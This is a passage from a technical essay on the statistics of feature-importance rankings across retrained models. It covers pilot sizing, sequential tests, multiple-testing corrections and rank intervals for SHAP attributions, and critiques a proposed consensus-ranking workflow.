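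For two exactly tied features, Z from five models exceeds 0.74 half the time. The formula therefore gives 25 models or fewer in half of these pilots, and in 17% of them it implies that the pilot was already large enough. A larger pilot doesn't solve this problem. With 20 models, the formula gives about 115 or fewer half the time, so for tied features the result depends mostly on the size of the pilot.

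When there is a real gap, the recommended number of models varies widely from pilot to pilot. At an SNR of 0.35, the formula gives 23 models if it uses the true values. If it uses estimates from a five-model pilot, it gives 11 or fewer 45% of the time, five or fewer 27% of the time, and more than 100 about 20% of the time.

In the running example, Z is 2.57, so the formula gives 3 models, fewer than the five in the pilot. Yet those five values of D are compatible with any SNR from zero to about 2.3. In the German credit example, the pilot's Z is 0.64, so the formula gives 34 models, but Caraker and colleagues stopped at 25.

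### How little a five-model test can detect

The table shows how informative five models are at different signal-to-noise ratios, assuming D is normal and the t-test uses the correct cutoff of 2.776.

| True SNR | Flip rate | Chance that the average has the wrong sign | Power of the t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 36% | 22% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 13% | 14% |
| 1 | 16% | 1% | 40% |
| 1.7 | 4% | Below 0.1% | 81% |
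| 2 | 2% | Below 0.1% | 91% |

With five models, reaching 80% power takes an SNR of about 1.7. At that SNR, fewer than one retraining in twenty reverses the order, so five models reliably detect only gaps that are already obvious.

Significant results from five models also exaggerate the gap. To pass the cutoff, the estimated SNR must be at least 2.776/√5, or 1.24. If the true SNR is 0.5, every pilot that reaches significance overestimates it by a factor of at least 2.5. An analyst who then used the formula to plan a follow-up would calculate that they need at most two models, when the correct number is 11.

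Caraker and colleagues recommend using the five-model Z-test to "confirm" that a pair is unstable whenever Z is below 1.96, although they acknowledge in a remark that the test is "a fast screen with limited power, not a certifier". A pair with a flip rate of only 10% gets a Z below 1.96 about one time in five. The evidence for instability is stronger for the German credit pair, because its Z of 0.64 is also below 1.16, the stricter cutoff for showing a flip rate above 10% with five models.

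### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, have studied this problem for longer. Their algorithms give very different scores with different seeds, and each run can take days. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) looked at 18 papers from a 2022 conference, all of which used a standard set of simulated robots. Eleven relied on three to five runs, and only three used more than ten.

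An early warning came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), which trained one algorithm with ten seeds and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups looked like two different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016. That figure is an average over the whole course of training, not the result of a single test. A permutation test on two groups of five cannot give a p-value below about 0.008.

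Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five runs of the same program and got a p-value of 0.031 from Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances. To find out how often this happens, they took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly drew two groups from them. With five runs per group, the t-test found a significant difference slightly more than 5% of the time, and a bootstrap interval did so about 10% of the time.

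They also showed that a pilot can make the required number of seeds look too low. Suppose the two algorithms' mean scores differ by 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting this with 80% power takes 17 seeds per algorithm, but if the pilot underestimates both standard deviations by 40%, the calculation gives seven. The chance of underestimating both by at least that much is only about 3%. But a test on D has only one standard deviation to estimate, so about one five-model pilot in six underestimates it by at least 40%.

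Colas and colleagues advise using at least 20 seeds in a pilot and then running more than the calculated number. With 20 models, the 95% interval for the variance of D is 0.58 to 2.1 times the estimate. That is much narrower than with a small pilot, but the upper end is still almost four times the lower end.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) reports a later, larger simulation. With five seeds per algorithm and normal scores, the t-test detected a difference of one standard deviation 28% of the time and two standard deviations 79% of the time. These figures are too optimistic for feature rankings. The difference between two independent scores varies more than either score, so a gap of two standard deviations corresponds to an SNR of only 1.41 for D. At that SNR, five values of D give a power of 66%, because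 they leave only four degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, compared with eight for two separate groups of five.

In the same simulations, the t-test and Welch's t-test were the most reliable, but their false positive rates rose to about 10% when one algorithm's scores were skewed, even with many seeds. The bootstrap needed about 50 seeds to be reliable.

The 2019 paper also warns against permutation tests with fewer than ten seeds. This seems to conflict with using the sign-flip test on D, but the warning probably comes from a bug in the paper's code. With two seeds per algorithm, a correct permutation test can't give a p-value below one third, so it should never reject, yet the paper's table shows it rejecting 30% of the time. This would happen if the code treated relabellings that tie with the observed difference as smaller.

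*What Broke & Why* (2026) reached similar conclusions about the number of seeds needed for reinforcement learning in post-training, the stage that refines an already trained model. The standard deviation between runs was about five percentage points. With that much noise, detecting a five-point gain takes 16 seeds for each of the two versions being compared, a three-point gain takes 44, and a two-point gain takes 99. According to the paper, many published gains are about two points, and almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

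### Planning from the smallest gap that matters

An analyst can decide in advance how large a gap would matter, rather than estimate the gap from the pilot. In the running example, a gap of 0.03 is about 8% of the two features' average attribution. If the pilot's standard deviation were exact, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size would require 7.85 × 0.0019/0.03² models, or 17.

The statistician Charles Stein published a method in 1945 that allows for the error in the pilot's standard deviation:

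1. Choose the smallest gap that matters, d, and the desired power.
2. Train the pilot models and compute their standard deviation, s.
3. Calculate M = (t₁ + t₂)² × s²/d² and round up. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, t₁ and t₂ are the 97.5% and 80% points of the t distribution with the pilot's degrees of freedom. If M is smaller than the pilot, use the pilot alone.
4. Train the remaining models and average D over all M of them.
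5. Divide the average by s/√M, still using the pilot's s, and compare the absolute value with t₁.

For a pilot of five models, t₁ is 2.776 and t₂ is 0.941. Step 3 gives 29.2, so the analyst needs 30 models in total and must train 25 more.

Using only the pilot's s in step 5 makes the test exact, even though it ignores the added models' information about the variance. For normal data, the average of all M models is independent of the pilot's standard deviation, so the statistic follows a t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The type I error is 5%, and the power is at least 80% for a gap of d or more, whatever the true standard deviation is. *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Statistics and Uncertainty Adjustments in Efficient Adaptive Design* (2011) warns that later versions of the method, which re-estimate the variance from all the data, may not keep the type I error at its stated level.

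With a pilot of five, Stein's method needs on average 76% more models than would be needed if the standard deviation were known. The total also has no upper limit, so an unusually noisy pilot can require hundreds of models. The same 2011 paper compared the method with tests that cap the sample size, using a first stage of five per group. It found that the capped tests needed far fewer observations when the data were noisier than expected.

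A second option is to replace the pilot's variance with an upper confidence limit. The table compares the results for the running example.

| How the analyst treats the pilot's variance | Models needed for a gap of 0.03 |
|---|---|
| As exact | 17 |
| Stein's method | 30 |
| 80% upper confidence limit | 41 |
| 95% upper confidence limit | 94 |

The upper limits give a stronger guarantee than Stein's method. Stein's method reaches 80% power on average over all possible pilots, but a pilot with a low s still leads to a weaker test. With a 95% upper limit, 95% of pilots lead to a test with about the planned power or more.

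These limits assume that D is normally distributed. *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) drops that assumption. It multiplies the pilot's variance by a safety factor and uses the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, to bound the chance that the inflated variance is still too low. The method suits simulations in which another draw takes almost no compute, which is rarely true of retraining.

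It is often better to start with a larger pilot. If ten pilot models had given the same standard deviation, Stein's method would require 21 models instead of 30. With 20 pilot models, it would require 19.

The analyst can also pool the variance over several feature pairs. Ten pairs with five models each would give 40 degrees of freedom if they were independent, and the 95% interval for the variance would narrow to between 0.67 and 1.64 times the estimate. But all the pairs come from the same five models, so one unusual model affects every pair and the real gain is smaller. Pooling also assumes that the pairs have equal variances, and features with large attributions usually vary more than features with small ones. For a pair that is noisier than the rest, the pooled estimate is too low and the analyst trains too few models. Pooling only pairs with similar average attributions reduces this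 problem, but it does not improve the estimate of the gap.

An analyst who sets the smallest effect as an SNR, as in the previous section, does not need a pilot, because the SNR already includes the noise.

### Adding models in stages

Training a few models, testing, and adding more only if needed can save a lot of computation. The ten-model step criticised earlier belongs to such a procedure, which Caraker and colleagues call Progressive DASH (DASH is their name for the consensus ranking):

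1. Train five models and run a screen that needs only one of them, comparing how often its trees split on each feature. Stop if it flags no pairs.
2. Train five more models and apply the Z-test to the flagged pairs. Report a pair as tied if Z is below 1.96.
3. If Z is borderline, between 1.5 and 2.5, train 15 more models and classify the pair with all 25.

They estimate that 40% of datasets would stop at five models, 35% at ten, and 25% would need all 25, for an average of 11.75 models per dataset. However, the second and third steps overlap, since a pair with a Z of 1.7 after ten models is "confirmed unstable" under the second and borderline under the third.

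A more serious problem is that the cutoffs are designed for a single test, as Caraker and colleagues point out. They call the procedure a practical heuristic and say that a proper sequential design should use corrected cutoffs. Each extra look at the data gives a tied pair another chance to pass. The looks aren't independent, because later ones include the earlier models. *Inference in group sequential designs with causal mechanisms* gives the correlation between two test statistics as the square root of the ratio of their sample sizes, so for looks after five and ten models it is 0.71. For three equally spaced looks, each at the 5% level, these correlations give an overall type I error of about 11%.

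That calculation assumes a known standard deviation. If an analyst estimated it from the models and applied the Z-test with a cutoff of 1.96 after 5, 10 and 25 models, the first test would have a type I error rate of 12.2%. The overall rate would be between 12.2% and 26.6%, the sum of the rates for the three tests.

### Corrected cutoffs for a fixed number of looks

Clinical trials often include planned interim analyses, so medical statisticians have developed several corrections for repeated testing. *Randomization in clinical trials with small sample sizes using group sequential designs* (Bodden, Hilgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ones. Pocock's boundaries use the same significance level at every analysis. O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries are very strict at first and relax later, so the last analysis is almost as easy to pass as a single test. Both assume equally spaced analyses.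 Lan and DeMets's method instead sets how much of the 5% error rate can be used as data accumulate, so it can handle analyses after 5, 10 and 25 models.

The published boundaries usually assume a known standard deviation. For small samples, Bodden and colleagues convert each boundary to a p-value, then find the t cutoff with that p-value. The table gives the converted cutoffs for looks after 5, 10 and 15 models.

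| Method | 5 models | 10 models | 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single t-test, no correction | 2.78 | 2.26 | 2.14 |
| Pocock, known standard deviation | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Pocock, converted to t | 3.63 | 2.76 | 2.57 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, known standard deviation | 3.47 | 2.45 | 2.00 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, converted to t | 10.2 | 3.04 | 2.20 |

With five models, the converted O'Brien–Fleming cutoff is so high that the first look is almost useless. Pairs can pass Pocock's cutoff, but only if the gap is very large. The running example, with a statistic of 2.57, passes neither.

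Bodden and colleagues caution that the conversion is approximate and can raise the type I error. The increase seems small in ordinary trials. In simulations of a three-stage trial, *Optimal multistage designs for randomised clinical trials with continuous outcomes* found error rates of 5.0% to 5.1% with converted cutoffs. In the same simulations, the z-test had a type I error of 18.9% when the design treated a guessed standard deviation of 3 as known and the true value was 5. About one five-model pilot in six underestimates the standard deviation by at least that proportion, so an analyst should never treat the pilot's value as exact in later looks.

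With so few models, a simpler correction is safer. Dividing the 5% equally among three looks after 5, 10 and 25 models gives t cutoffs of 3.96, 2.93 and 2.57. If D is normal, each look has a type I error of 1.67%, so the overall rate can't exceed 5%, however the looks are spaced. These cutoffs would fix the main statistical flaw in Progressive DASH. They reduce power at the last look, where 80% power requires an SNR of about 0.7, compared with 0.58 for a single t-test on 25 models. If a pair exceeds none of the three cutoffs, its order is undecided, which doesn't mean the two features are tied.

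### Tests that allow a look after every model

Abraham Wald's sequential test checks the evidence after each observation. It compares two specific hypotheses, such as a mean gap of zero and a mean gap of 0.03 in favour of A, by dividing the probability of the data under the second by their probability under the first. For a type I error of 5% and a power of 80%, the analyst declares a gap when this ratio reaches 16, declares no gap when it falls to 0.21, and otherwise trains another model.

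In the running example, the ratio after five models is 15.8, just short of the limit, assuming the pilot's standard deviation is the true one. If the true standard deviation were two thirds higher, the ratio would be only 2.7. Wald's basic test therefore isn't suitable for small ensembles unless the analyst knows the standard deviation from earlier work.

Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance*, give a test that doesn't require the standard deviation. If t is the usual t statistic after M models, the analyst computes

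G = √(c²/(M + c²)) × (1 + M/((M + c²)(M − 1)/t² + c²))^(M/2)

and declares a gap as soon as G reaches 20. The statistic behaves like a gambler's capital in a game that is fair if the mean gap is zero. The gambler starts with 1, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The type I error is therefore at most 5%, even if the analyst checks after every model and never sets a final number.

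The analyst chooses the constant c, and 1/c should be roughly the expected SNR. The choice affects the test's power but not its error guarantee. Choosing the best c for each ensemble size gives cutoffs for t of about 5.3 with five models, 3.9 with ten and 3.3 with 25. But the analyst must fix c in advance, so it can be tuned to only one of these sizes. A test tuned for 25 models can't reject with five, because G stays below 10 however consistent the differences are. With c = 1, the cutoffs are 8.5, 3.9 and 3.4. In the running example, G is only 2.5.

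This freedom is useful when models are trained one at a time and nobody knows how many the budget will allow. For three planned looks, the divided t cutoffs are lower and so give more power. Both methods assume that D is normal, although Wang and Ramdas prove that their intervals become valid in large samples for any distribution with a finite variance.

Mathieu and colleagues' AdaStop test makes weaker assumptions. Researchers train two algorithms in batches of runs, do a permutation test after each batch, and divide the permitted error among the tests. Mathieu and colleagues prefer batches to Wald's one-at-a-time approach because researchers usually train several models in parallel. On the robot-control data from Colas and colleagues' 2019 paper, AdaStop with up to five batches of four had 82% power and used about 12 runs per algorithm on average. A t-test with a fixed sample size needed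 15 runs per algorithm to reach 80% power.

Mathieu and colleagues used AdaStop to compare four algorithms on several robot tasks. Five runs were sometimes enough when the algorithms clearly differed, but the pairs that AdaStop classed as equivalent took the maximum of 30. Two features with closely matched attributions would likewise require the maximum number of retrained models.

Small batches limit AdaStop in a different way from the t-tests. A permutation test on very few runs has only a few possible p-values, and it might be that none of them is below the share of the error available at that look. With batches of one run and at most three looks, the power was zero. Mathieu and colleagues recommend that the batch size times the number of looks be at least 30. A sign-flip test on D would have the same limit. Its smallest p-value with five models is 0.0625, so a first look at five models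 could never end the search.

AdaStop's exact guarantee holds only when two algorithms have the same distribution of scores, not just the same mean. In one simulation with equal means, one algorithm scored slightly low in 90% of runs and much higher in the rest, and AdaStop reported a difference up to 20% of the time. Skewed differences cause the same problem for a sequential test on D as for a single test, and stopping early makes it worse because the analyst may stop before any extreme seed appears.

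## Testing many pairs and reporting a ranking with ties

A model with 30 features has 435 pairs. If all the features were tied, testing every pair at a true 5% level would produce, on average, about 22 false findings of a gap. The Z-test with five models and a cutoff of 1.96 has a type I error of 12.2%, so it would produce about 53. Every pair uses the same few models, so false findings tend to occur together, and one set of models can produce far more of them than another.

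The sample code from Caraker and colleagues applies the cutoff of 1.96 to every pair without correcting for the number of pairs. Real data contain fewer tied pairs than this extreme case, so they produce fewer false findings, but the analyst doesn't know which findings are false.

### False claims of order and false claims of instability

A false ranking does harm when someone acts on which feature came first. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender that tells rejected applicants the main reason for the decision, using 25 XGBoost models and five correlated kinds of income. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason depended on which of the 25 models the lender used. These attributions were for individual applicants, but a global ranking of salary above bonus can be just as arbitrary.

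A false claim of instability leads the analyst to treat two features as interchangeable when one reliably contributes more. The workflow of Caraker and colleagues counts every pair below the cutoff as unstable, so raising the cutoff makes this error more common.

The solution is to allow three results for each pair: ordered, shown to be unstable, or undecided. Claims of order and claims of instability each need their own test and correction for multiple testing. To claim that a pair's flip rate is above 10%, an analyst with 25 models needs at least six reversals if they test only that pair. If they test all 435 pairs and divide the 5% error rate among them, they need at least ten.

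### Corrections for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 435 pairs, each p-value must be below 0.05/435, or 0.000115. The chance of one or more false claims of order is then at most 5%, no matter how the tests depend on one another. The table gives the effect on a t-test, assuming D is normal.

| Models, M | t cutoff, one pair | t cutoff, 435 pairs | SNR for 80% power, one pair | SNR for 80% power, 435 pairs |
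|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 0.58 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

With five models, the correction makes the test almost useless, because a pair needs a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 8 to pass, and such a pair would practically never reverse. With 25 models, the correction raises the required SNR moderately. With fewer than 15 models, neither the sign test nor the sign-flip test can pass the corrected threshold, even if every model gives the same order.

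Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and always finds at least as many differences. The analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/435, the next with 0.05/434, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The gain is usually small. With 25 models, the t cutoff falls from 4.6 to 4.1 after 300 significant results.

An analyst who can accept a few errors in a long list may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of the claimed orders that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/435 and accepts the orders with the k smallest p-values. If it accepts 300 orders with 25 models, the t cutoff is only about 2.2, but about 15 of those orders could be false. The procedure is proven to control the rate when the tests are independent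 or have certain kinds of positive dependence, but pairs that share features may not meet either condition. A version that is valid under any dependence divides each threshold by 6.65 for 435 tests.

Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary here because the 435 differences come from only 30 attributions per model. If feature A happens to look too important in these models, the error affects all 29 of its pairs at once. Resampling methods measure this overlap. The analyst shifts the attributions so that every feature has the same average, then repeatedly draws models with replacement, keeping each model's 30 attributions together, tests all the pairs, and records the smallest p-value. A pair's adjusted p-value is the share of repetitions whose smallest p-value was at or below the pair's own. The step-down version repeats this for the pairs that remain after each rejection. Five models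 are too few for resampling, since many draws would contain only two or three different models.

The alternative of flipping the signs of all the differences in a model together can be inexact with three or more features. Suppose that in each model one of three tied features gets all the credit. The difference within each pair is symmetric around zero, so the sign-flip test works for each pair alone. But reversing every sign would give a model in which one feature trails two equal ones, which training never produces.

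### Testing fewer pairs

Caraker and colleagues recommend testing only pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. In a synthetic experiment with 500 features, this reduced the number of pairs from 124,750 to 2,250. With 25 models, the Bonferroni cutoff for t would fall from 6.9 to 5.2. In the Taiwanese credit card data, 29 pairs met the condition, which gives a cutoff of 3.5.

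This selection doesn't bias the tests, because it uses only the input data, not the attributions. But it misses pairs of uncorrelated features with about equal importance, which can also swap ranks. The analyst should fix the threshold in advance. Caraker and colleagues used 0.3 instead of 0.5 for the German credit data. Any correction should count all the pairs that the final threshold includes.

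Choosing pairs by their attributions and then testing them on the same models biases the test. Suppose 30 features are tied and their attributions vary independently by the same amount. The highest and lowest average attributions will typically be 2.9 standard errors apart, so an analyst who looks at all 435 differences and tests only the largest will nearly always find a gap.

The bias can also make a pair look less stable. The single-model screen of Caraker and colleagues flags pairs of features that the model's trees split on about equally often, so the two features probably have similar attributions in that model. Including that model in the later Z-test pulls the average difference towards zero. Their adaptive procedure does this when it adds five new models to the first five. An analyst can avoid both biases by choosing pairs with one set of models and testing them with another, or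 by correcting for every pair they could have chosen.

### Intervals for every rank

Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, turn pairwise tests into a confidence interval for each feature's rank. Their method starts from a table with one row per observation and one column per feature. For SHAP, a row holds the absolute SHAP values for one explained case, and the average of a column is the feature's global attribution. The method then has four steps:

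1. For every pair, run a paired t-test in each direction.
2. Adjust the p-values with Holm's procedure or by resampling.
3. For each feature, count how many features it significantly beats and how many significantly beat it.
4. Counting from the least important feature, set the lowest possible rank to one plus the number of features it beats. Set the highest possible rank to the total number of features minus the number that beat it.

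If all the claimed orders are correct, every interval contains its feature's true rank. So the chance that any interval is wrong is at most the chance that any claimed order is false, which the correction limits. The guarantee covers all the intervals together, so an analyst can look at the ranking first and then report only the top few features.

In an example with seven features that predict bicycle rentals, Neuhof and Benjamini explained 50 cases and allowed a 10% chance of any error. The intervals for hour, year, weather and day each contained a single rank. The working-day feature ranked fourth, with an interval from third to fifth.

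In simulations with normal data, the intervals all covered the true ranks in almost 100% of repetitions. The target was 90%, so the intervals were wider than necessary. A simpler method, which bootstraps the ranks and uses the middle range of their distribution as the interval, missed the target in some settings. The resampling adjustment gave slightly narrower intervals than Holm's procedure when attributions were correlated. For XGBoost models, it did worse than Holm at the smaller sample sizes, which started at 100 cases, so it may also do worse with only 25 models.

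The method failed when the attributions had very long tails. In a random forest with 30 features, the Holm version covered all the true ranks in 8% of repetitions with 100 cases and 1% with 500 or more. The resampling version's coverage fell from 63% with 100 cases to 14% with 3,000. Neuhof and Benjamini traced errors to features whose averages were almost identical and depended on rare, extreme values. They recommend a robust test when this happens.

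Most of these experiments concern one trained model, so the intervals show only how the ranking might change if the analyst explained other cases. To cover retraining, each row must hold the global attributions from a different model. Neuhof and Benjamini demonstrate this with permutation importance on data about reoffending. They trained 10 and then 40 random forests on samples of about 3,000 cases and explained all of them on the same 600 cases. With ten models, the intervals showed an uncertain ranking. The full dataset has only 6,172 cases, so the training samples overlapped heavily. A claim about new data would therefore need the correction for shared data.

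With 30 features and five retrained models, the largest t statistic would again have to reach 15, or every rank interval would run from 1 to 30. The intervals also describe average attributions, so they don't bound the flip rate.

### Verifying only the top ranks

Many reports need only the first few places, and these take less evidence. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker test whether the feature with the highest score really is the most important. For each rival, they calculate how likely such a large lead would be if the two were tied, given that the leader came first. The largest of these p-values decides the result. It usually belongs to the runner-up, and it then equals the p-value of an ordinary two-sided Z-test,

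p = 2 × (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (x₁ − x₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²),

where x₁ and x₂ are the two scores and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard errors. No division by the number of features is necessary, because the leader has to beat every rival and not just one of them.

If the leader passes, the procedure tests the second feature against all those below it, then does the same for the third, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With a 5% threshold, there is at least a 95% chance that all the verified ranks are correct. A related procedure verifies which features belong to the top K, without ordering them, by requiring each feature in the set to beat each one outside it.

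The proof assumes that the scores are independent, normal and unbiased, with known standard errors. In Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments on neural networks, the highest error rate for any explained input was 4% at the 5% threshold, 8% at the 10% threshold and 12% at the 20% threshold. On the German credit data, their procedure tended to verify more ranks than the Holm version of Neuhof and Benjamini's method. Even so, it verified a median of only one or two ranks, depending on the threshold.

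They also propose two ways to keep sampling until the top K features pass. SPRT-SHAP adds samples in batches and replaces the p-values with likelihood ratios, in the manner of Wald's sequential test. Its error rates never exceeded the thresholds, but it failed to verify the order of the top five features in nine of ten settings. StableSHAP is faster. When two features fail the test, it discards their samples and draws new ones, using

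n = (z/gap)² × (s₁² + s₂²)

samples for each feature, where z is the normal cutoff, the gap is the estimated difference between the two scores, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of single samples. Its error rates reached 10% and 20% at those thresholds but didn't exceed them.

Discarding the old samples makes each attempt independent, but each extra attempt still adds a chance of error. If two features are tied and each attempt has a 10% chance of a false result, five attempts have a 41% chance of at least one. The experiments rarely test this because exact ties between features are unusual for a single input.

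All of this applies to one fixed model and the noise in estimating its SHAP values. To cover retraining, each sample would have to be a newly trained model. Two of the assumptions would then fail: attributions from the same model are not independent, since credit can shift from one correlated feature to another, and the analyst has to estimate the standard errors from a few models.

A simple replacement is to test the leader against each other feature with a one-sided paired t-test. With 30 features, dividing the 5% significance level by 30 is enough, because a false claim requires either one of the 29 other features to beat the true leader or the true leader to beat a feature tied with it. With 25 models, the leader needs a t of 3.3 against every rival, compared with 4.6 when testing all 435 pairs. With five models, it needs 6.3 instead of 15.

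### When ties don't form groups

The bicycle example also shows why ties are hard to report. Temperature ranked significantly higher than month, but working day, which ranked between them, was not significantly different from either. If "not significantly different" meant "tied", working day would be tied with both, so temperature and month would have to be tied too.

The significant results don't have this problem. A's average lead over C is the sum of its lead over B and B's lead over C, while the standard deviation of the difference between A and C is at most the sum of the other two standard deviations. The t statistic for A over C is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two, so if A beats B and B beats C at the same cutoff, A must also beat C. Counting models doesn't guarantee this, because A could rank above B in 80% of models and B above C in 80%, yet A above C in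 only 60%.

Significant results from paired t-tests therefore form a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) recommend reporting explanations this way, stating an order only if every model with good enough performance agrees on it. Each model's ranking is transitive, so the orders that all the models agree on are transitive too.

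Their motivating example has four features and five neural networks with similar accuracy. Features 1 and 2 play identical roles in the function that generated the data. For the case they explained, four networks ranked feature 2 higher and one ranked feature 1 higher. Averaging either the attributions (4.65 against 3.90) or the ranks put feature 2 first. The network that disagreed had the second-best test error of the five, so there was no good reason to ignore it. The partial order only ranks features 1 and 2 above feature 3. It leaves out feature 4 because the networks disagreed about whether its contribution was positive or negative.

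In the full method, Laberge and colleagues consider every model of a given type whose loss is below a chosen limit, rather than retraining models. They use optimisation to check whether any of these models reverses the order of two features. This is practical for linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests. It is stricter than testing retrained models, because it includes models that the training procedure would never produce. They prove that any order the method reports also appears in the averaged rankings, provided all the averaged models are within the loss limit. If the limit is too loose, almost no order holds in every model. They choose the limit by plotting how many orders still hold as it rises.

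An analyst can apply the same rule to global attributions from retrained models, but unanimity among only five models is weak evidence. If all 435 pairs were tied, about 27 would agree in all five models by chance. With 15 models, the expected number falls to 0.03, and unanimity is exactly what the sign test requires after a Bonferroni correction for 435 pairs. With many more models, the rule becomes too strict. A pair with a flip rate of 2% has a 74% chance of unanimity among 15 models but only 13% among 100.

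A diagram with an arrow from each feature to those below it can show a partial order in full. A list of tiers is easier to read but loses some information. For the bicycle data, the tiers would be (1) hour, (2) year, (3) temperature, working day and month, (4) weather, and (5) day, with a note that temperature ranked above month. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) also suggests tiers as a fallback when the order of some neighbouring pairs in a ranking is uncertain.

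### Consensus rankings, overlapping intervals and RoSHAP

Caraker and colleagues say their consensus ranking reports equivalent features as tied. They prove that such features have exactly equal average attributions in a balanced ensemble, where each feature is the first one used in the same number of models. The proof assumes that attributions are proportional to the number of splits. In practice, the averages will almost always differ slightly, so a consensus ranking contains no ties until the analyst adds them with a test.

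How the SHAP values are averaged also matters. In their paper on first-mover bias, Caraker and colleagues average each case's signed SHAP values across models, so contributions with opposite signs cancel. The test on D corresponds to taking absolute values within each model before averaging across models.

Another approach is to give each feature a confidence interval and report a tie if two intervals overlap. Caraker and colleagues compared such a method, CI SHAP, with a consensus of 25 models on synthetic data.

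| Method | Flip rate, correlation 0.5 | Flip rate, correlation 0.7 | Flip rate, correlation 0.9 | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Consensus of 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 40 of 40 |
| CI SHAP | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% | About 22 of 40 |

CI SHAP's flip rates aren't comparable with the others, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge, because they cover only the pairs it ranked, which were presumably the easier ones. At a correlation of 0.9, it ranked 22 of the 40 pairs, so a fair comparison would measure the consensus on the same 22. (Two groups of five features have only 20 pairs within groups, so the count of 40 may include each pair twice.) CI SHAP left nearly half the pairs unranked and still had almost the same flip rate as the consensus, possibly because its intervals don't include the variation between models, since only the consensus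 trained several models.

Overlap is also an inefficient test. If two attributions are independent and equally precise, their 95% intervals separate only when Z reaches 2.77, rather than the 1.96 that a direct test of the difference requires. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, which considers uncertainty in the outputs of a tree's leaves, similarly recommends examining the difference directly, because the extremes of two features' intervals may never occur together. Intervals for single features still have other uses. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) derives large-sample intervals for the average of a feature's absolute SHAP values raised to a power, but leaves tests of feature relevance for later work.

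Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, instead build consistency into the score. They retrain the model on bootstrap samples, add up each feature's absolute SHAP values over the cases left out of the sample, and compute

RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m²/s,

where P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature contributes nothing, m is the median of its nonzero totals, and s is the standard deviation of its totals. A feature scores highly if it contributes often, strongly and consistently.

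In a simulation with 10 real signals among 1,000 features, RoSHAP ranked eight of the signals in the top 12, with either 1,000 or 10 bootstrap runs. SHAP values from a single model ranked only four that high and gave the strongest signal a score of zero. RoSHAP is therefore a promising way to select features, but it doesn't settle the order of two features. The top four were signals 1, 3, 4 and 2 with 1,000 runs, and signals 4, 1, 2 and 3 with 10 runs. Xiang and colleagues don't provide an error rate for such comparisons.

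RoSHAP also measures something different from mean absolute SHAP. In the running example, A has the higher attribution in four of five models, but its attributions vary about five times as much as B's. The RoSHAP scores computed from these five models are 4.0 for A and 15.3 for B, so B ranks first by a wide margin even though it doesn't contribute more.

### What to report

A report on the order of features should let a reader work out what the analyst tested and how many chances there were to find something. It should include:

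- the training procedure, including what varied between models and whether they shared data;
- the attribution measure, the cases explained and, if relevant, the background sample;
- the number of models, and whether the analyst fixed it in advance or added models in stages;
- for each pair of interest, the mean gap and the flip rate, each with a confidence interval;
- the number of pairs tested, how the analyst chose them, and the correction used.

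A single measure of agreement between whole rankings can't replace the results for pairs of features. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, the average rankings from different types of model had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98, largely because most of the 47 features had little importance in every model. For a report on the most important features, the overlap between top-five lists is more informative. Across pairs of seeds, it averaged 0.80 for one type of boosted tree model and 0.38 for a neural network, where 1 means identical lists. An overlap of 0.38 corresponds to slightly fewer than three shared features out of five.

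Caraker and colleagues offer standard wording for model documentation that names a group of correlated features, gives an estimated flip rate, and tells readers to treat the features as "interchangeable contributors". Naming the group and giving the flip rate are good practice, but an unstable order does not show that the features are tied. Calling them interchangeable requires an equivalence test with a stated margin. Without one, the report should say that no order was established.

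Their wording for groups also includes the claim that the group's total attribution is stable. This is plausible when retraining shifts credit between features, but the analyst should check it by adding up the attributions within each model. In the running example, the total for A and B has a standard deviation of 0.046, slightly more than the 0.044 for their difference. The wording also includes the advice that any feature from the group can be chosen for a smaller model without losing quality. Attributions can't show this, so the analyst would have to remove the group's other features, retrain and compare the accuracy.

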